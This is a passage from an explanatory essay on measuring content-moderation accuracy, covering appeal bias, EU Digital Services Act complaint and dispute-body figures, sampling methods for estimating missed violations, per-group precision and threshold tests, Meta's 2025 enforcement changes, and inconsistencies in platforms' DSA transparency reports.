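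A decision to appeal is itself evidence. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts that score 0.8, so 80 break the rule and 20 do not. If half the innocent authors appeal but only a tenth of the others do, innocent authors will file 10 appeals and the others 8. Only 44% of the appealed posts break the rule, so a reviewer who still relies on the 0.8 score will reject too many appeals. But the platform can't restore every appealed post, because everyone would then learn to appeal.

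*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures on complaints during the EU law's first two years. Users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Wrongful decisions are therefore common in absolute terms, but we can't infer that 30% of all decisions are wrong, because users are more likely to contest bad ones. To estimate the overall error rate, we would also need to know what share of decisions users contested and how many uncontested decisions were wrong.

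Stieffatre reports that in the first half of 2025 the EU's independent dispute bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

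Appeals Centre Europe decided more than 10,000 disputes that year but saw the content in fewer than 3,000, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. When it did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre decides for the user by default, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). This puts the burden of production on the platform, which makes sense because the platform has the post and the user may have lost access to it.

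Default decisions can make the results look worse for platforms than they are. If every decision the centre made without seeing the content was a default, users won nearly nine in ten cases overall, but most of those wins don't show whether the platform was right. The centre's first report had a similar mixture, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society noted. More than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions went against the platforms, but not always because the centre had found them wrong.

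By the end of March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions, but had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those it decided, RTÉ reports. The centre's decisions are not binding. Among the decisions against Meta that the company had responded to by August 2025, it had carried out about half, or around 100 cases, an earlier RTÉ report found. So a user can win by default because the platform sent no evidence and still not get the account back. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are discussing standards for handling such cases, Tech Policy Press reported in June 2026.

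### Why reversal rates mislead about groups

Comparing reversal rates can give a platform the wrong answer about which group its system treats worse if the groups appeal at different rates. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two communities, and every appeal against a wrongful removal succeeds while every other appeal fails.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 400 |
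| Appeals against wrongful removals | 100 | 40 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 200 | 120 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 33% | 25% |
| Wrongful removals never corrected | 100 | 360 |

The system makes twice as many mistakes in B, yet B has the lower reversal rate. B's members may appeal less often because the form is only in a foreign language, they expect to lose, or they fear giving their names. If the platform retrained its classifier on successful appeals, it would have 100 corrected examples from A and only 40 from B, so the classifier would probably improve more for A, which already had fewer mistakes.

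A high reversal rate can be just as misleading if people appeal only when they expect to win, as Maryland's film exhibitors did. Making appeals easier could then lower the reversal rate while correcting more errors. If B's members had appealed 200 wrongful removals and 300 correct ones, only 40% of their appeals would have succeeded, but 200 wrongly removed posts would have been restored instead of 40.

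## Checking the errors once the system is running

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people contest. A platform needs people to review random samples of both flagged and unflagged posts to find out whether its threshold produces the intended tradeoff.

### Why missed violations are expensive to count

Suppose a system flags 10,000 of a million posts. If 90% of a sample of the flagged posts break the rule, about 9,000 of the flags are correct and 1,000 are false positives. If 0.2% of a sample of the other 990,000 posts break the rule, the system has missed about 1,980 violations. Recall is then 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,980), or about 82%.

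The number of posts that people must label to estimate a share p within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a precision near 90% and a margin of three points, the platform needs a sample of about 384 flagged posts from each group it wants to check. If 0.2% of unflagged posts break the rule, reviewers would have to read about 192,000 of them to find 384 missed violations. At 100 posts an hour, one person could label the flagged posts in about four hours, but the unflagged ones would take roughly a year of full-time work.

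The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. Only about 38 of the 384 flagged posts are false positives, so the platform can estimate the number of false positives only to within about 30%. Estimating missed violations to within 30% would take about 21,000 posts, still 55 times as many. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains that YouTube needed roughly 100 violations to get an estimate within 20%, and that random samples of videos often contained no violations of the rarer rules.

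A company can therefore check its false positives every week but may hardly ever check what it misses. This is risky because raising the threshold usually improves precision, so a team that measured only precision would consider the change a success even if the system missed more violations. In the earlier example of a million posts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91 increases precision from 79% to 95% but also increases the number of missed violations from 2,790 to 4,540.

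### Sampling more of the suspicious posts

A platform can label fewer posts by sampling higher-scoring unflagged posts at a higher rate, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. With a threshold of 0.91, the system in that example leaves 998,500 posts unflagged. A simple random sample would need about 21,000 of them to estimate the number of missed violations within 20%. Sampling each score separately gives the same precision with about 5,770.

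| Score | Unflagged posts | Violations among them | Posts to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2,500 | 1,750 | 190 |
| 0.30 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 450 |
| 0.001 | 990,000 | 990 | 5,130 |

Each violation that labellers find in the top row stands for about 13 posts, and each one in the bottom row stands for about 193, so one wrong label in the bottom row changes the estimate by about 193 posts. The bottom row needs most of the labels because it is so large, but the 5,130 posts labelled there will contain only about five violations.

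The reduction in labels depends on how well the scores separate violations from innocent posts. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) needed 15% to 42% fewer labels in six Reddit communities when they sampled by score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that weighting a sample at Pinterest by score as well as by views put 6 to 11 times as many violations in it. The number of labels needed doesn't fall by the same factor, because low-scoring posts add much of the uncertainty.

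A biased classifier doesn't bias this kind of estimate, since people decide what breaks the rule and the platform knows how likely it was to pick each post. But the estimate may be very imprecise for a group whose abusers have learned to get low scores. Liu suggests drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to the scores, so that people always label some posts with low scores.

### Labels from people who can read the post

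The people who label the sample should not know a post's score, whether the system flagged it, or what reason the system gave. Anyone who knows that a whole batch was flagged will expect to find violations, so the platform should mix flagged and unflagged posts. Labellers do need to see the surrounding conversation and know the dialect.

Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company checks its removals, says that two people may label the same post and a third settles any disagreement. If each labeller independently gets 10% of posts wrong, the final label will be wrong for only about 2.8% of posts. But if they all make the same mistakes because none of them knows a local expression, the final label will still be wrong for 10%, and adding more labellers with the same gap in their knowledge won't help.

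Small labelling errors matter most among unflagged posts. Suppose labellers recognise 90% of real violations and wrongly mark 0.2% of innocent posts, and they say that 0.5% of the unflagged posts break the rule. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this, in which r is the share of violations the labellers recognise and f is the share of innocent posts they wrongly mark:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

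The true share is then 0.003 / 0.898, or about 0.33%. Two in five of the apparent violations were labelling mistakes. To estimate r and f, the platform needs experts in the rule to label some of the same posts.

Pinterest now has a language model label most of its sample. The model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' on posts that experts had already judged, at less than a tenth of the cost. People check a random part of each day's sample, and the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules don't supply the labels. This separation matters because a model that misread a dialect when flagging posts would probably misread it again when auditing them. Even two different models could make the same mistake, so people who know each group's dialect should label part of that group's sample.

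### A separate sample for each group

An overall sample can almost completely hide a small group's high error rate. Suppose 9,500 flagged posts come from community A, where precision is 92%, and 500 come from community B, where it is 52%. Overall precision is 90%. A random sample of 384 flagged posts will contain only about 19 from B, so it can estimate B's precision only to within about 22 percentage points. The platform has to draw a separate sample of 384 from B, which is most of B's flagged posts.

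With 384 posts from each community and precision near 90% in both, the margin of error on the difference in precision is about four points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. If the company published the sample size and margin for each group, outsiders could judge such gaps themselves and see which groups the company had never checked.

### The standard the system really applies

Precision is measured over everything the system flags, including clear violations, but the choice of threshold affects only the doubtful posts. Suppose the system flags 1,000 posts in each of two communities and is right about 900 in both. Its precision is then 90% in each.

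| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations flagged | 600 | 800 |
| Doubtful posts flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Doubtful posts that break the rule | 300 | 100 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Share of violations among doubtful posts | 75% | 50% |
| Implied cost ratio | 3 | 1 |

Precision is the same in A and B, but the system flags doubtful posts on much weaker evidence in B. If the platform had decided that a false positive was three times as bad as a false negative, it would be following that decision only in A.

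This is why the Facebook team, which thought groups should usually face the same standard, looked at posts right at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, Bakalar and colleagues might take posts from one group that scored between 0.70 and 0.90, label them, and fit the line

Y = β₀ + β₁ × (score − 0.80)

Y is 1 if a post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Posts closer to the threshold get more weight. A post that scored 0.85 gets 67% of the weight of one that scored 0.80, and a post that scored 0.89 gets 2%. At the threshold the last term is zero, so β₀ is the estimated share of violations there. The team then repeats the test for the next group and checks whether the difference is bigger than chance would explain.

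This test requires reviewing far fewer posts than a search for missed violations, because violations are common near the threshold. Estimating a share of 75% to within three percentage points takes about 800 posts per group, or somewhat more because posts farther from the threshold count for less. But the test can't detect violations with scores far below the threshold, such as 0.001, so a platform still needs the large sample of unflagged posts to estimate recall.

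### Checking the human reviewers

Human reviewers don't give scores, so the Facebook team used the signal detection model described earlier to estimate the reviewers' threshold from the reviewers' mistakes. Experts first decide which posts really break the rule. Suppose 30% of the posts in each community's review queue do.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent posts wrongly marked | 10% | 5% |
| Violations missed | 10% | 20% |
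| Posts judged correctly | 90% | 90.5% |
| Impression needed to act (t) | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Distance between the two averages (d′) | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Probability of a violation at the reviewers' threshold | 30% | 54% |

The model measures impressions in standard deviations above the average innocent post. Since 10% of A's innocent posts exceed the reviewers' threshold, a bell curve puts that threshold at 1.28. The average violation must then be another 1.28 higher for reviewers to miss 10% of violations, which makes d′ 2.56. The odds that a post exactly at the threshold breaks the rule are

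(violations / innocent posts) × exp(t × d′ − d′² / 2)

For A the second factor is 1, so the probability is the same as in the whole queue, 30%. For B the factor is about 2.7, which raises the probability to 54%. The reviewers are about equally accurate in both communities, but they act against A's members on much weaker evidence.

The model assumes two bell curves, so it can give the wrong answer when posts fall into three kinds, such as obvious violations, obviously harmless posts and ambiguous ones. It also can't explain why d′ is low. Reviewers may struggle to tell B's jokes from threats because the posts are hard to judge, or because the reviewers don't care about B and hurry. Giving the same posts to reviewers from B would help show which explanation is right.

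### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta's decision to require more confidence before removing posts is the best-documented recent change to a large platform's thresholds. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one to two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, which means precision was between 80% and 90%, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta then raised thresholds, required several layers of review in some cases, switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, and gave others more information. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on users' reports.

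Meta said that this halved mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By the summer the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures in December, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale reported in the Post Millennial that, by Meta's count, this still left more than 36 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16 million on Instagram in three months. At the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

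Fewer mistakes don't prove that decisions have become more reliable. If 150 of a company's 1,000 daily removals are wrong, and later 75 of 500 are wrong, it has halved its mistakes, but its precision is still 85%. Meta acknowledged that it was acting on less content in several areas. It published no American precision figure for either date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction in mistakes came from better decisions and how much from acting on less content. Several changes also happened at once, so it's impossible to isolate the effect of the thresholds.

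Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That figure is close to a false positive rate, so counting harmless posts such as birthday greetings makes it look smaller, as Facebook's researchers had warned.

### What happened to the violations that stayed up

Meta tracks missed violations mainly through prevalence, which it defines as the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. It says prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

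| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Higher | Its changes to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
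| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Some of the increase was a side effect of removing fewer innocent posts, as Meta said. The change in labelling makes the rest hard to interpret, because labellers who apply a rule more strictly will find more violations even if people post the same things. Meta could have separated the two effects by having the newly trained labellers relabel some of the older samples.

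Facebook had better results with adult nudity and sexual activity, whose share of views fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% over the first half of 2026. Meta credits the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If precision held steady, changing the threshold alone could not have produced this improvement.

Recall can't be calculated from prevalence, because prevalence is measured in views and recall in posts. A platform that quickly removes the ten most popular violations and misses 990 obscure ones may have a very low prevalence and a recall of 1%. Views are a good measure of harm when a graphic video shocks everyone who sees it, but a poor one for a threat to a councillor, which may do most of its damage with a single view.

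The overall precision figure has a similar problem, because spam dominates the average. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 200 million pieces of spam with 91% precision and 5 million posts for incitement with 60% precision. Overall precision is still 90%, although two in five of the posts removed for incitement were removed by mistake. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore measures precision for each kind of violation before it adds up its mistakes. The headline figures don't include those results or precision by language or group.

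### Narrower rules and the critics

In January 2025 Meta also narrowed some of its rules, including those on hateful conduct. Posts that the new rules permit no longer count as missed violations, even though the people they target still see them.

The digital rights group SMEX rightly argues that figures from before and after January 2025 are therefore not comparable, and that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. SMEX also suggests, less convincingly, that reported prevalence is too low because Meta's systems now detect less. But Meta estimates prevalence by labelling a sample of what people viewed, whether or not its systems flagged it.

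SMEX reports that Meta's Oversight Board made 17 recommendations in April 2025. The Board asked Meta to assess how the new hateful conduct rules affected human rights, particularly for LGBTQ people, immigrants and people outside the West, and to publish its progress every six months. It also wanted better enforcement against bullying where victims have to report the abuse themselves. SMEX says the Board worried that a higher threshold would leave harmful but legal posts up for longer in places where few people report them. The Board also asked Meta to make its figures comparable over time. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, said that hate and harassment had become more visible since the change.

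Meta answers that it has to balance missed violations against mistakes that frustrate too many people. It says it still looks for the most serious violations without waiting for reports, and hides bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), by the end of 2025 the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the Board recommendations it had responded to.

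This defends having a tradeoff, but it doesn't explain why Meta chose this one. To do that, the company would have to say how many more missed violations it was willing to accept for each wrongful removal it prevented. It could also apply the old and new rules to the same sample of posts, which would show how much of any change came from the wording of the rules. Pinterest does something similar when it changes a rule, by relabelling older samples.

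Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announced that newer models would take over more decisions once they consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the newer models caught more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says the models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but it gives no error rates for those languages, and a model can be much less accurate in some languages than in others.

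### What European law makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Since July 2025 they have had to follow common templates from the European Commission (2025), which require figures for accuracy, precision and recall.

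Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure because violations are rare. If 0.2% of posts break the rule, a system that never flags anything is 99.8% accurate. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed any news comment containing one of ten words. It was nearly 95% accurate, but only 58% of the comments it removed were toxic (its precision), and it found only a third of the toxic comments (its recall). They argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, since precision reflects respect for free expression and recall reflects protection from discrimination.

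The first reports to use the templates cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures from eight platforms. The last column, which is not in their study, is the share of tested posts that must have broken a rule for the three figures to fit together:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

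| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
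| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

Facebook reports finding a much smaller share of violations than TikTok does, but the two companies probably measured different things. If 96% of the posts in TikTok's test broke a rule, the test can't have been a random sample of what people upload. It may have consisted mostly of posts that TikTok already suspected, in which case its recall leaves out the violations it never suspected. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, perhaps because they are averages from different countries. YouTube's accuracy is almost 99% even though its reported recall is close to zero. The law doesn't specify which posts platforms must test or who decides what counts as a violation, so each company can choose a test that makes it look good.

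Meta's European figures include recall, which its global reports leave out. They imply that Facebook's automated tools miss about 22 violations for each innocent post they wrongly act against, and that Instagram's miss about 12. These ratios only compare numbers of errors, so they don't show how bad Meta considers each mistake, but the public can use them to start asking whether it accepts the result.

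The results by language are incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn reported on 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. National figures are a weak substitute for figures by language, since a country can have several official languages, as Belgium does with three. Even a report covering all 24 official EU languages would leave out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak, as well as every dialect.

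The figures are also hard to check against the database where platforms must record each decision. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only 170,000. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

Outsiders can estimate recall when posts are public and violations are fairly common. Wei and colleagues labelled 400 comments from each of six Reddit communities and found that moderators had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in a politics forum, compared with 84% in a legal advice forum. Both figures are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and assumed that every removal was correct.

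### When to reset the threshold

The clearest sign that a threshold needs resetting is a change in the percentage of posts right at the threshold that break the rule. If a platform has chosen a cost ratio of 4, that percentage should be about 80%. If it falls to 65%, the platform is flagging posts on weaker evidence than it intended. It should recalibrate the scores or raise the threshold to the score at which 80% of posts break the rule.

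When abuse rises, the right threshold depends on whether the classifier's scores are still calibrated. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares two assumptions a platform might make between checks. One is that the scores stay calibrated, in which case more posts will reach the threshold but the platform can leave it unchanged. The other is that violations and innocent posts each get the same spread of scores as before, but there are more violations. If violations double from a low level, the odds that a post is a violation roughly double at every score. A post scoring 0.80 then has about an 89% chance of being a violation, and the platform should lower its threshold to about 0.67 to keep an 80% standard. It can find out which assumption fits by labelling a few hundred new posts near the threshold.

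The platform should run the same test whenever it updates the model, changes the prompt or rewrites a rule, before the change reaches all users. It also has to revisit the cost ratio if the harms change. If it starts suspending accounts for a violation that used to get a warning label, a threshold that was right for the label will be too low, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Error figures sometimes change because something in the system is broken. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of innocent posts Meta removed, and the right response was to fix it. Pinterest alerts an engineer when a weekly figure changes by more than the smallest amount its sample can reliably detect, which is about 5% to 6.5% from the average in three of its policy areas. Dobi and colleagues found that daily changes often came from inconsistent labelling or a shift in what people were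 posting about, so a platform should rule those out before adjusting the threshold.

Platforms that check many groups will also get false alarms. With 20 groups and a 95% confidence level, about one group will seem to have changed in each round even if none has. Repeating the test on a fresh sample from that group will usually show whether the change is real, and a few hundred extra labels are well worth it to avoid changing the standard for everyone by mistake.
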